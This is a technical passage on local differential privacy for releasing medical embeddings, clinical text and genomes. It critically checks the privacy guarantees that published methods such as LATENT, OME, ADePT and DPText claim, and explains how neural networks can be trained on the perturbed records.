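Suppose the hospital clips each embedding to a Euclidean length of at most 1. Two clipped embeddings can point in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 on each value. Over 512 values, the noise has a length of about 219, compared with at most 1 for the embedding.

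Adding noise to embeddings is still an improvement on adding it to pixels. The noise is 110 times as long as the largest possible difference between two embeddings, compared with 1,240 times for images of 65,536 pixels.

The hospital can reduce the noise further by projecting the embedding onto fewer dimensions, which means replacing its 512 values with, for example, 16 weighted sums of them. It then clips the result to length 1 again. Each value still gets noise with a standard deviation of 9.7, but the total length of the noise falls from 219 to 39.

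Shorter embeddings help when the recipient has to learn which direction separates sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose the two groups are equally large and their average embeddings differ by a distance of 0.5. To keep the noise in the estimated difference no larger than the difference itself, the recipient needs about 770,000 patients if each embedding has 512 values, but only about 24,000 if it has 16.

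Projecting the features to fewer dimensions loses information. A random projection to 16 dimensions typically changes the distance between two records by about 18%, which may hide a difference that matters for the diagnosis. A projection designed to keep the useful directions works better, but the hospital must either choose it using public data or use part of the privacy budget to fit it to its own patients' embeddings.

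Du and colleagues measured both effects on text. They used BERT, a public language model that turns a sentence into 768 values, and added a trainable projection before the noise and another after it to restore the original size. The table shows accuracy on two of their yes-or-no tasks, judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a passage contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The noise is multidimensional Laplace noise, and its average length follows from the mechanism's formula.

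| Dimensions | Average noise length | SST-2, with noise | SST-2, without noise | QNLI, with noise | QNLI, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 92.1% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| 64 | 6.4 | 83.3% | 92.7% | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| 256 | 25.6 | 67.9% | 92.3% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
| 768 | 76.8 | 55.2% | 92.1% | 58.4% | 91.3% |

Without noise, reducing 768 values to 16 hardly lowered performance on these tasks. On a few harder tasks, Du and colleagues saw a notable drop when they used fewer than about 10 values.

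These results are too favourable for a hospital to rely on, partly because the stated ε of 10 is a metric ε, as in the singular value method for images. Embeddings of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so the ordinary local ε is 20 for one release. The experiments used three passes through the data, which brings the total to 60. The labels in the table had no protection. At an ordinary ε of 1, the same kind of noise on 16 values would have an average length of 32 instead of 1.6.

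The projection was also trained along with the rest of the network. A hospital that releases its data once cannot do this, so it would need a projection fixed beforehand and might lose more accuracy than the "without noise" columns suggest.

### LATENT

Arachchige, Bertok and colleagues report much better results at a much smaller ε in *Local Differential Privacy for Deep Learning* (2019). Their method, LATENT, is meant for sensitive data such as health records, but they tested it on two standard sets of non-medical images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks.

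For MNIST, the method works as follows:

1. Run the image through convolution layers, which combine neighbouring pixels. These layers keep their initial weights and are never trained, so they reveal nothing about anyone. They output 9,216 numbers.
2. Rescale the numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Write each number as 10 bits: one for the sign, four for the whole part and five for the fraction.
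4. Join all the bits into one string of 92,160.
5. Flip bits at random and send the result to the recipient, who trains the remaining layers on it.

Arachchige and colleagues suggest that the convolution layers add some privacy even before the noise, because their output has fewer dimensions than their input. For MNIST, however, the layers turn a digit's 784 pixels into 9,216 numbers, almost 12 times as many.

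Under plain randomised response, each of the 92,160 bits gets an equal share of ε. At ε = 0.5, the share is 0.0000054, and each bit stays correct with probability 0.5000014. The released string is then almost pure noise. To make it usable, Arachchige and colleagues introduced "utility enhancing randomization", which has an extra coefficient, α. It treats even and odd positions in the string differently:

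- a 1 in an even position stays 1 with probability α/(1 + α);
- a 1 in an odd position stays 1 with probability 1/(1 + α³);
- a 0 in any position stays 0 with probability αe^(ε/92,160)/(1 + αe^(ε/92,160)).

They set α to 7, the lowest value at which their networks trained reliably. The next table shows what happens to each bit when α = 7 and ε = 0.5.

| Position | True bit | Chance of releasing 1 | Chance of releasing 0 |
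|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Even | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Odd | 1 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Odd | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The following table gives the reported accuracy on test images. The DP-SGD figures are those that Arachchige and colleagues quote for comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LATENT, ε = 2 | LATENT, ε = 0.5 | DP-SGD, ε = 2 | DP-SGD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
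| MNIST | 98.16% | 95.67% | 96.37% | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.75% | 91.34% | 91.47% | 67% | Not given |

On both datasets, accuracy was slightly higher at the smaller ε, where the noise should be stronger. On CIFAR-10, the private network also beat the ordinary one by almost 13 points. Much of this gap arose because the researchers enlarged the images and added 150,000 altered copies of the 50,000 training images only for LATENT. With these changes and no flipped bits, the network reached about 95%, so flipping bits lowered accuracy by about four points. The copies also weaken privacy, because each original image enters the training data four times on average. Even if the guarantee held for each copy, the image's total ε would be about 2 instead of 0.5.

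### Why LATENT's guarantee fails

The calculation below tests LATENT's bit probabilities against the definition of local differential privacy. It is not in the paper, but it uses only the probabilities given there.

At ε = 0.5, no output may be more than e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely under one record as under another. If two records differ only in one even-position bit, a released 1 in that position has probability 87.5% when the true bit is 1 and 12.5% when it is 0. The ratio is seven, so that bit alone has an ε of ln 7, or 1.95. Even with α = 5, its ε would be 1.6, more than three times the budget for the whole string.

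Odd positions give weaker privacy. A released 1 is 43 times as likely when the true bit is 0 as when it is 1, so ε is 3.76 for each of these bits. If two records can differ in every bit, as Arachchige and colleagues assume, the total ε for the string is about 263,000.

If a mechanism truly satisfies ε = 0.5, an attacker choosing between two equally likely records is right at most 62% of the time. With LATENT, the attacker is right 87.5% of the time when one bit in an even position differs, and 99.8% of the time when nine such bits differ.

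The error is in the proof in the paper's Appendix F. The proof assigns a factor of α²e^(ε/92,160) to each even position and e^(ε/92,160)/α² to each odd one. Half the positions are even and half are odd, so α cancels and the product is e^ε. But the definition of local differential privacy has to hold for every pair of records, including pairs that differ only in even positions, where α does not cancel.

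The factor for odd positions is also wrong. It should compare the probabilities of the same released bit under two different true bits, but the proof divides by the probability that a 1 turns into a 0. With α = 7, this gives a factor of about 1/49, but a worst-case ratio cannot be below 1, because swapping the two records inverts the ratio.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Differentially Private Text Representations*, reused the same probabilities for text, calling the method optimized multiple encoding (OME) and writing λ in place of α. Their proof has the same cancellation. Their results show that accuracy depends on the coefficient and hardly at all on ε. The table gives accuracy at ε = 1 on two tasks: sorting spoken-style requests into seven intents, and judging whether IMDb film reviews are positive.

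| λ | 1s kept in even positions | Odds change from one even bit | Accuracy, seven intents | Accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | About 1 | 13.0% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 10 | 85.4% | 64.0% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 50 | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 100 | 91.4% | 67.3% |
| No noise | – | – | 94.2% | 70.7% |

At ε = 1, the odds can change by a factor of at most 2.7 for the whole record. Only λ = 1 meets this limit, and at that setting the network did no better than guessing on either task. With λ fixed at 100, raising ε from 0.5 to 10 increased the accuracy on intents only from 91.3% to 91.9%. Both teams attributed the small effect of ε to the large sensitivity and presented it as an advantage, but it means that ε no longer controls how much noise the data receives.

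*Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) tests an attack on 512-value embeddings from ResNet-18, the image network in the 2020 medical benchmark. The attacker, a dishonest server, sets up one artificial neuron that responds to noisy versions of a target's embedding and to little else. If the server finds that the neuron responded during a training step, the target was probably in the data.

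With OME, the attack was right about 90% of the time on photographs of faces and on CIFAR-10, and more than 95% of the time on a third image collection, for ε from 1 to 10. The target was in the data half the time, so if OME satisfied ε = 1, no attack could be right more than 73% of the time. The better explanation for these results is that OME does not meet its stated ε, although the paper treats them as proof of a strong attack on a valid mechanism.

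The same experiments tested BitRand, a related method that adds less noise to the bits that matter more. The attack was right at least 58% to 67% of the time at ε of 3 to 4, depending on the images, and classification accuracy fell sharply at ε of 1 to 2. However, the paper's formula for BitRand does not satisfy its stated ε either. At ε = 1 with ten bits per value, the first bit of each value can change the odds by a factor of 2.4, so the first bits of two values together exceed the limit of 2.7 that ε = 1 allows.

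Later work still accepts these guarantees. For example, *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) describes OME as a local differential privacy mechanism. Text researchers have found different errors in other methods that perturb embeddings. According to *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022), the ε values in two earlier papers must be multiplied by the number of values in the embedding. *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022) proves that another method, DPText, is not differentially private.

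### Embeddings of medical images

None of the accuracy figures above come from medical data. *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs* (2025) does use medical images. It handles the first layers soundly, because every hospital turns its images into embeddings with the same pretrained network, DINOv2, so no patient affects the weights. But the hospitals share the data through a generative model, a network that produces artificial examples, trained with differential privacy, instead of adding noise to each embedding. Each hospital must therefore hold the true embeddings and act as the trusted party, as in central differential privacy.

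A hospital that wanted to release individual embeddings would also have to protect the diagnosis attached to each one. Suppose it divides a record-level ε of 10 into 1 for a yes/no diagnosis and 9 for an embedding that a fixed projection has reduced to 16 values. Randomised response would then flip 27% of the diagnoses, and the multidimensional Laplace noise would have an average length of 3.6, compared with at most 1 for the embedding. A large set of patients might still be enough to train a simple classifier, but the guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak.

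If a patient has several scans, the hospital can average their embeddings before clipping the average and adding noise. The recipient can send the trained layers back to the hospital, which can run them on new patients' exact embeddings without releasing anything. If the recipient keeps the layers, as the server does in the system from Du and colleagues, each prediction requires another noisy embedding and adds to that patient's total ε.

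## Adding noise to clinical text and genomes

The methods in the previous section release lists of numbers, but some recipients want text that people and language models can read. To produce such text, the hospital's computer can add noise to the embedding of a word or document and then convert the noisy embedding back into words.

### Replacing one word at a time

Ordinary local differential privacy works badly for single words, because every word must be able to turn into any other. With a vocabulary of 319,000 words, k-category randomised response at ε = 1 keeps about one word in 117,000. At ε = 10 it keeps 6.5% of words and replaces most of the rest with unrelated words.

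Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, used metric privacy, the same relaxed guarantee as the singular value method for images. Researchers first developed it for hiding people's locations. For any two inputs x and x′ and any output y, it requires

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y],

where d is the distance between the inputs. The protection therefore weakens as the distance grows. If d is 1 for every pair of different inputs, the definition becomes ordinary local differential privacy.

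The mechanism looks up each word's embedding, adds noise in a random direction and releases the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. If embeddings have n numbers, the noise has an average length of n/ε. Swapping one word for another changes the probability density of the noisy embedding by a factor of at most e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between the two words' embeddings. Picking the nearest word is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken this guarantee. For a whole text, d is the sum of the distances between corresponding words.

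The table shows how far the released version of "Patient with schizophrenia stopped taking clozapine" can shift an attacker's odds between that sentence and three alternatives. The example sentence and the distances are invented.

| Alternative sentence | Total distance | Largest change in odds, ε = 0.5 | Largest change in odds, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient with psychosis stopped taking clozapine" | 2 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
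| "Patient with asthma stopped taking salbutamol" | 4 + 5 = 9 | 90 | more than 10¹⁹ |
| Six unrelated words, each 5 away | 30 | 3.3 million | more than 10⁶⁵ |

If each embedding has 50 numbers, the noise at ε = 0.5 has an average length of 100. This is 20 times the distance between two unrelated words, so the output would be close to random. At ε = 5 the average length is 10, and the released sentence might be "Patient without psychosis stopped taking lithium". Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings even when their meanings are opposite, which is a particular problem in clinical notes.

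A metric ε of 0.5 can therefore give a whole document much weaker protection than an ordinary ε of 0.5. If two 300-word notes differ by a distance of 5 at every word, the exponent in the privacy bound reaches 0.5 × 5 × 300 = 750. The mechanism also keeps the number of words, so notes of different lengths can never produce the same output, and no finite ε covers all possible notes.

Feyisetan and colleagues ran the mechanism 1,000 times on each word. At ε = 5, every word produced at least 300 different replacements, and no word came back unchanged more than 500 times. In separate tests with longer embeddings, a film-review classifier trained on perturbed text lost less than 2% of its accuracy at the better settings, while performance fell most on question answering. They also tested whether an auditing program could identify whose search queries had been used to train a system. Its AUC was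 0.04 at ε = 12 and 0.98 at ε = 52. An attacker who reversed the program's ranking at ε = 12 would score 0.96, although Feyisetan and colleagues count the 0.04 as strong privacy.

### The French hospital documents

Tchouka, Couchot and colleagues, in *Differentially private de-identifying textual medical document is compliant with challenging NLP analyses*, applied metric privacy to the records of a French public hospital. They changed only the identifying details. A French language model, trained further on hospital sentences, finds the details, and a program replaces them:

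- Names become other names chosen at random.
- Dates and ages receive Laplace noise, measured in days for a date and in years for an age.
- Towns become other towns, with a preference for those with a similar population and similar rates of cancer and stroke.

They set ε = 1 and divide it among the details in a document. Their fictional example describes a Mr Durand, aged 40 and born in Dijon, who was in hospital from 12 to 26 February 2020 after a road accident. This text has two dates, an age and a town, so each gets ε = 0.25. The released version describes a Mr Julien, aged 37 and born in Besançon, who was in hospital from 20 February to 1 March.

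With a privacy budget of 0.25 per detail, the noise on the age has a standard deviation of 5.7 years. The released age can change the odds that a patient is 40 rather than 41 by a factor of at most 1.3, but the odds that they are 40 rather than 80 by as much as 22,000. The guarantee for towns is incomplete because the program draws each replacement from a short list that depends on the true town, and the proof covers only replacements with a non-zero probability. If a town is on Dijon's list but not on Marseille's, releasing it rules out Marseille as the true town.

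To measure how much the noise reduced performance, the researchers trained a neural network to assign diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The corpus had 56,000 documents and 6,160 different codes, of which 3,722 had fewer than ten examples.

| Version of the documents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
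| Details replaced by the mechanism | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Details replaced by labels such as "LOC" | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Tchouka and colleagues report a relative loss of 6.8% with the mechanism and 12% with labels. The mechanism's advantage over labels is only 0.02, which could be chance, because their best architecture's score on the original documents differed by the same amount in another experiment (0.45 instead of 0.47).

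The loss is small mainly because the symptoms, diagnoses and treatments stay in the text unaltered. Anyone can still read that the patient had a road accident, so the document as a whole has no local differential privacy. The ε also covers only the details that the language model finds. In a test on 375 documents, the model missed 3.6% of all such details, including 49% of organisation names and 68% of ID numbers, and these stay as the doctor wrote them. Tchouka and colleagues warn that patients could still be re-identified from the protected documents and that the hospital cannot distribute them. They ran all their experiments inside the hospital.

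### Rewriting the whole document

*Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) notes that a local guarantee for a whole document has to cover every possible document, including the diagnoses, so researchers need a large ε.

One approach uses an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder turns a text into a list of n numbers, and a decoder writes a text from the list. ADePT, which Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy published in 2021, clips the list to a Euclidean length of at most C, adds Laplace noise to each number and passes the result to the decoder. Decoding is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee depends entirely on the noise.

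*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) proved that ADePT adds too little noise. Laplace noise must be scaled to the largest possible sum of absolute differences between two lists, but ADePT uses 2C, the largest straight-line distance between them. Suppose every number is C/√n in one list of n numbers and −C/√n in the other. Both lists have Euclidean length C, but their absolute differences add up to n · 2C/√n = 2C√n. The noise is therefore about 6 times too small for a list of 32 numbers and 32 times too small for 1,024. When Habernal simulated lists of 32 numbers, the absolute differences added up to more than 2C for almost every pair.

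ADePT's published accuracies were achieved at a larger ε than the paper states. Its noise is √n times too small, so the true ε is √n times the claimed one, and a claimed ε of 1 would be between 5.7 and 32 for these list sizes. ADePT's true ε is still proportional to the claimed one, whereas in LATENT the stated ε hardly affected the noise. The exact ε for ADePT can't be calculated because its paper does not give the length of the list. Habernal expects either repair, clipping the sum of absolute values or using the correct sensitivity, to lower accuracy.

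DPText, another autoencoder, has a worse error. It learns ε during training, so it has to generate its noise with a formula that training can adjust. It draws a uniform random number v and computes −b · sgn(v) · ln(1 − 2|v|), where b is the noise scale and sgn(v) is the sign of v. This gives Laplace noise if v lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but DPText draws v between 0 and 1. The logarithm is undefined when v is above 0.5, and the noise is always positive when v is below 0.5. A released value of 0.1 could then come from a true value of 0 but never from a true value of 1, so the privacy loss is infinite.

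*How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* traces this formula through four papers. Those papers' accuracies do not correspond to any ε, so they are not evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making text private. The paper also describes a test that researchers can run on their own code. The test perturbs a list of zeros and a list of ones 10 million times each, rounds the outputs and takes a majority vote to guess which list was the original. If the guesses are right more often than ε allows, the code is faulty. The test confirmed the error in ADePT, but passing it does not prove that a mechanism is private.

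### Text methods of 2025 and 2026

Many newer methods use a language model to write the text and randomise its choices. DP-Prompt asks a model to paraphrase a document and picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, favouring those the model rates highly. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) used DP-Prompt with an ε of 1.14 to 1.6 per token. These values add up under composition, so a 300-token note would have a total ε of 343 to 480. Methods that perturb a document's embedding need an ε of around 1,000 for meaningful output, according to *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025).

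*Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) reduces the number of random choices. Its method, DP-ST, breaks a document into short statements of subject, verb and object and replaces each with a similar one from a public collection of 13.4 million. A language model then writes a new text from the replacements.

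Their tests set ε for the whole document, at 0.1, 0.5 or 1 times the average number of words. At the lowest setting, a 100-word document has an ε of 10, so if it contains ten statements, each has an ε of 1. Each statement's replacement comes from a cluster of related statements, averaging 67 to 268 members, and the privacy guarantee applies only within that cluster. At ε = 1, the best match in the cluster is at most 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the worst. Most of the meaning that survives therefore comes from the choice of cluster, which is not protected. If "patient has schizophrenia" falls in a cluster about mental illness, its replacement will also be about mental illness.

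Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, measured leakage directly by having an attacker match each rewritten text to its source among several candidates. They compared six methods and found that the same stated ε can allow very different amounts of leakage. In one example at ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned a customer review almost word for word, ADePT produced unrelated words, and DP-ST produced "I have used it."

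These results provide little evidence about training a clinical network. Meisenbacher and colleagues included 2,393 Reddit posts about mental health in their tests, but the only prediction tasks they used to measure usefulness were about whether customer reviews were positive.

### Why hiding part of a genome is not enough

Most of the genetic differences between people are at known positions in the genome called single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs. A person has two copies of each position, so a SNP's value is 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies with the rarer variant. According to *Privacy considerations for sharing genomics data* (Oestreich, Chen and colleagues, 2021), 30 to 80 independent SNPs are enough to identify someone.

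People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so one SNP often predicts another. When James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published his genome, he left out the APOE gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Other researchers soon showed that nearby SNPs could reveal his risk anyway.

A person's genome can also be partly inferred from relatives' genomes. A child with a value of 0 cannot have a parent with a value of 2, because that parent would have passed on a copy of the rarer variant. Police identified the "Golden State Killer" through distant relatives who had uploaded their DNA to consumer databases.

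Noise weakens these links but does not remove them. With three possible values, randomised response at ε = 1 releases the true value 57.6% of the time. Suppose 20% of copies in the population carry the rarer variant. If a child's released value is 0, the odds that a parent has 0 rather than 2 rise by a factor of 2.4, even though the parent released nothing.

### Local privacy for linked positions

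Yilmaz, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic Data Sharing under Dependent Local Differential Privacy*, tested an attack on genomes perturbed in this way, using 1,000 SNPs from each of 156 people. For each SNP, the attacker rules out a possible value if at least 3% of the other released values each imply that its probability is below 2%.

Their mechanism removes such values before the attacker can. It processes the positions one at a time, rules out any value that conflicts with those it has already chosen for release, and applies randomised response to the values that remain. If only one remains, it releases that value, even when it is the true one. The guarantee, (ε, T)-dependent local differential privacy, limits the odds only between values still possible given up to T other positions, and does not cover positions where only the true value is left.

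The table shows the attacker's average error at ε = 1 per position, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Mechanism and attacker | Average error |
|---|---|
| Randomised response, attacker ignores the links | 0.78 |
| Randomised response, attacker uses the links | 0.348 |
| New mechanism, same attack | 0.483 |
| New mechanism, attacker adapts to its settings | 0.42 |

The researchers measured usefulness by querying a beacon, a service that reports whether anyone in a dataset carries a given variant, about 1,000 SNPs in 60 people. The new mechanism gave about 95% correct answers even at small ε, compared with under 70% for randomised response. The true answer was "yes" for 743 SNPs, so a beacon that always answered "yes" would have been 74.3% accurate.

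The 95% is probably too favourable. Yilmaz and colleagues calculated the links between SNPs from the same 156 people whose genomes they then perturbed. If none of the 156 carries a variant, the table of links alone rules it out, and the beacon correctly answers "no" without using any information from the released genomes. Removing unlikely values may also delete the rare combinations that a network would need in order to learn about an inherited disease.

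The ε of 1 covers one position, so by composition the total for 1,000 positions is 1,000. An attacker with two candidate genomes that differ at 80 independent positions can identify the right one more than 99.9% of the time by comparing them with a release perturbed by randomised response at ε = 1 per position. If the whole record had an ε of 1, each position would get 0.001, and each released value would be correct 33.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The mechanism's proof also takes the order of positions as given, but the faster version uses the true genome to choose the order, and the stated ε does not account for what this may reveal.

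Yilmaz and colleagues propose calculating the largest ε a donor can use without exceeding the limits relatives have set for themselves. The calculation leaves out relatives who have already shared their own genomes, because including them would usually reduce the donor's ε to zero.

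## Training a neural network on perturbed records

The recipient of perturbed records can train on them with any method, because nothing computed from the released records can weaken the privacy guarantee. The simplest method is to treat the released values as true. A network trained this way learns a distorted version of the links between patients' measurements and their illnesses, and adding more patients does not remove the distortion. But the recipient knows which mechanism and ε the hospital used, and can use them to correct part of the distortion.

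### Noisy inputs make effects look smaller

Suppose the risk of an outcome rises linearly with a variable. Least squares, the usual way to fit the line, estimates the slope as the covariance of the variable and the outcome divided by the variance of the variable. Independent noise added to the variable leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases the variance. If V is the variance of the true values and N the variance of the noise, the fitted slope is V/(V + N) times the true one.

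For a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance V is 1/12. Laplace noise has a variance of 2/ε², so the slope shrinks to 4% of its original size at ε = 1 and to 81% at ε = 10. The table compares this with the piecewise mechanism from Wang and colleagues, which adds less noise. Each ε applies to one variable.

| ε | Share of the slope left, Laplace noise | Share of the slope left, piecewise mechanism |
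|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 7% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% |
| 5 | 51% | 83% |
| 10 | 81% | 99% |

Real measurements usually cluster in part of their permitted range, which makes the shrinkage worse. If glucose readings have a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL within a range of 40 to 400, Laplace noise reduces the slope to 49% of its noise-free value at ε = 10 and to 1% at ε = 1.

The slope of a fitted straight line is easy to correct. The released values have variance V + N, and N is public, so the recipient can work out V and divide the slope by V/(V + N). This restores the slope's average size but multiplies its random error by (V + N)/V, which is 25 for Laplace noise at ε = 1 in the evenly spread example.

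With enough released records, a neural network learns to predict the average outcome among patients with the same released value. Those patients have different true values, so the averaging flattens curves, and a neural network has no single slope that can be rescaled to correct this. For example, both low and high blood potassium are dangerous. Suppose patients' potassium levels are spread evenly over the permitted range, and 50% of those in the lowest and highest fifths die, compared with 10% of the rest. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the best possible prediction of a patient's risk of death from a released value is always between 24% and 27%. At ε = 10, the predictions range from 12% to 45%.

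Qin and Bai describe the same flattening as a weighted average over the true records. When ε is large, nearly all the weight is on true values close to the released one. As ε approaches zero, the weights become equal, and the network's prediction becomes the same for everyone.

Shrinkage makes the predicted risks wrong, but the AUC can still be good if the network uses only one variable and risk rises steadily with it, because the flattened curve ranks patients in the right order. The order can change when a network combines several variables with different amounts of noise. For example, if age carries less noise than creatinine and older patients tend to have higher creatinine, the network will attribute part of creatinine's effect to age.

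### Noisy labels and the corrected loss

The label, which is the diagnosis the network learns to predict, is part of the record and needs noise too. For the five grades of diabetic retinopathy, five-category randomised response releases the true grade with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 4), which is 0.40 at ε = 1 and 0.83 at ε = 3. It releases each wrong grade with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 4), which is 0.15 at ε = 1 and 0.04 at ε = 3. The mechanism ignores the order of the grades, so it is as likely to label a healthy eye with the most severe grade of disease as with the mildest.

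Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. Let ℓ(j) be the loss for one patient if the label were grade j. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, ℓ(j) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to grade j. If the patient's true grade is y, the average loss over the random released grade is

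p·ℓ(y) + q·(the sum of ℓ(j) over the other four grades) = (p − q)·ℓ(y) + q·S,

where S is the sum of ℓ(j) over all five grades. The recipient can calculate S without knowing the true grade. Subtracting q·S and dividing by p − q gives the corrected loss for a released grade r:

L(r) = (ℓ(r) − q·S)/(p − q).

The average of L(r) over the random draw of r is ℓ(y), the network's loss on the true grade. L(r) uses the same correction that turns a count of noisy "yes" reports into an estimate of how common a disease is. At ε = 1, the correction multiplies the loss on the released grade by 3.9 and subtracts 0.58 times S.

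A large network can drive this loss towards minus infinity by memorising a patient's released grade and giving every other grade a probability near zero, which makes S very large. Training therefore encourages the network to memorise the noise. A safer version applies the noise to the network's predictions instead. If the network gives grade j a probability of f, the chance that the hospital releases grade j is q + (p − q)f. The recipient trains the network to predict the released grades through this formula, then drops the formula when using the network on patients. This loss can't go below zero, and at ε = 1 the loss from a single wrong label can't exceed 1.9.

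Both corrections need the exact noise probabilities. The hospital chose these, whereas a researcher would have to estimate the probabilities of ordinary clerical errors. Neither correction fixes mistakes that doctors made before the hospital added noise.

Without a correction, the network still tends to identify the most likely grade, because q + (p − q)f rises with f, but its probabilities are wrong. Under yes/no randomised response at ε = 1, it predicts a 28% risk for a patient whose true risk is 2%. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, they will treat every patient.

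Noise in the inputs and noise in the labels both shrink the linear effects a network can learn, and the two reductions multiply. Suppose a hospital splits a record-level ε of 10 equally over eight variables and a yes/no diagnosis, so that each value gets about 1.1. With Laplace noise and evenly spread variables, the noisy inputs shrink a linear effect to 4.9% of its true size, and the noisy label halves that to about 2.5%.

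### Releasing true inputs with noisy labels

A hospital could avoid most of this loss by perturbing only the diagnosis and releasing everything else unchanged, so that the whole privacy budget goes to one value. Qin and Bai's formulas show that for a yes/no label, the best classifier for the noisy data is also the best for the true data.

This arrangement, label-only privacy, makes sense when the recipient already holds the inputs. A research biobank might have participants' scans and ask a hospital which of them later developed dementia. The hospital's answers are the only new information, and randomised response protects them.

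Randomising only the labels seldom suits the release of medical records, because the inputs are as sensitive as the label and often reveal it. A retinal photograph shows the damage that the grade describes, so a recipient with a good grading network can infer the grade from it. Doctors diagnose diabetes from HbA1c, so randomising the diagnosis while releasing the test result protects very little. Because the inputs carry no noise, the release has no finite record-level ε.

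### Denoising, pretraining and averaging

The recipient can try to remove noise from the records before training. The best linear estimate of a single variable's true value shrinks the released value's distance from the average by a factor of V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 on a variable averaging 0.5, a released value of 1.5 becomes 0.54. Training on these estimates restores the size of a linear effect, but it adds no information, and a network could learn the same rescaling itself.

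Denoising helps more when it uses outside knowledge. If public data show how creatinine and urea rise together, a patient's noisy readings of both can be combined to estimate each more accurately. A program trained on public X-rays can remove graininess because it has learned what lungs usually look like. For the same reason, it may replace a small tumour with normal tissue, and the tumour would then be missing from the data used to train a diagnostic network.

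The recipient can also pretrain the network on public records or images, then use the perturbed records to adjust only the last layer or two, so that fewer weights have to be learned from noisy data. If the public records have labels, the recipient can run them through the hospital's mechanism and train the network to predict the true label from the noisy version, so that it learns what the noise looks like. Pretraining uses none of the privacy budget, but its benefit depends on how closely the patients in the public data resemble the hospital's. If they are very similar and the public dataset is large, the perturbed records may add little.

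Averaging many networks reduces the random differences between them but not a distortion they all share. Qin and Bai's diabetes experiment, described earlier, illustrates this. In each random split, they trained 30 small classifiers on 414 people's perturbed records, each on a random 60 of those people. Thirty other groups of 60 people then checked one classifier each. The table gives average error rates. For the vote and the plain average, they instead divided all 2,214 training patients among 30 classifiers and used no feedback.

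| Record-level ε | One small classifier | Majority vote of 30 | Plain average of 30 | One small classifier, reversed if it seems wrong more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.6% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 48.5% | 48.1% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 38.1% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| 1,000 | 26.6% | 22.8% | 22.2% | 26.0% |

At ε = 1, voting was barely more accurate than one small classifier. Reversal helped much more, but it only reduced the error to about 34%, which is probably the error of always giving the same answer. At ε = 0.1, reversal hardly helped because the feedback was too noisy. If 60 people report through randomised response, the estimate of a classifier's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points at ε = 1 and 129 at ε = 0.1. At the smaller ε, the decision whether to reverse a classifier is therefore nearly random.

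Qin and Bai conclude that when the noise is heavy, more people should be used to check classifiers and fewer to supply training records. They also tested the method on a week of activity-monitor readings from 2,410 American women. They reduced each woman's readings to six numbers and used these to predict whether her HDL cholesterol was healthy. They report substantial gains over the other classifiers. Giving every woman the same prediction would be wrong for 35% of them, so the gains matter only if the error falls below that. The paper's classifiers include logistic regression and support vector machines, but no neural network.

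### Training on noisy records, predicting for real patients

In the clinic, a doctor enters a patient's exact measurements into a network trained only on noisy ones. Qin and Bai treat this as transfer learning, in which a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. Their upper bound on the extra error includes three terms for the gap between the noisy and the true data, none of which shrinks as the number of training patients grows.

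A network trained on noisy records can perform poorly on a doctor's exact measurements. Most networks rescale each input by its standard deviation in the training data. For a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laplace noise at ε = 1 makes that standard deviation five times too large. Exact measurements rescaled this way all fall between −0.35 and 0.35, and the network gives most patients a prediction close to the average. The recipient of the records can avoid this by working out the true standard deviation from the known noise distribution. Adding the same kind of noise to the doctor's measurements would also make them match the training data, but a patient's prediction would then change each time the doctor asked for it.

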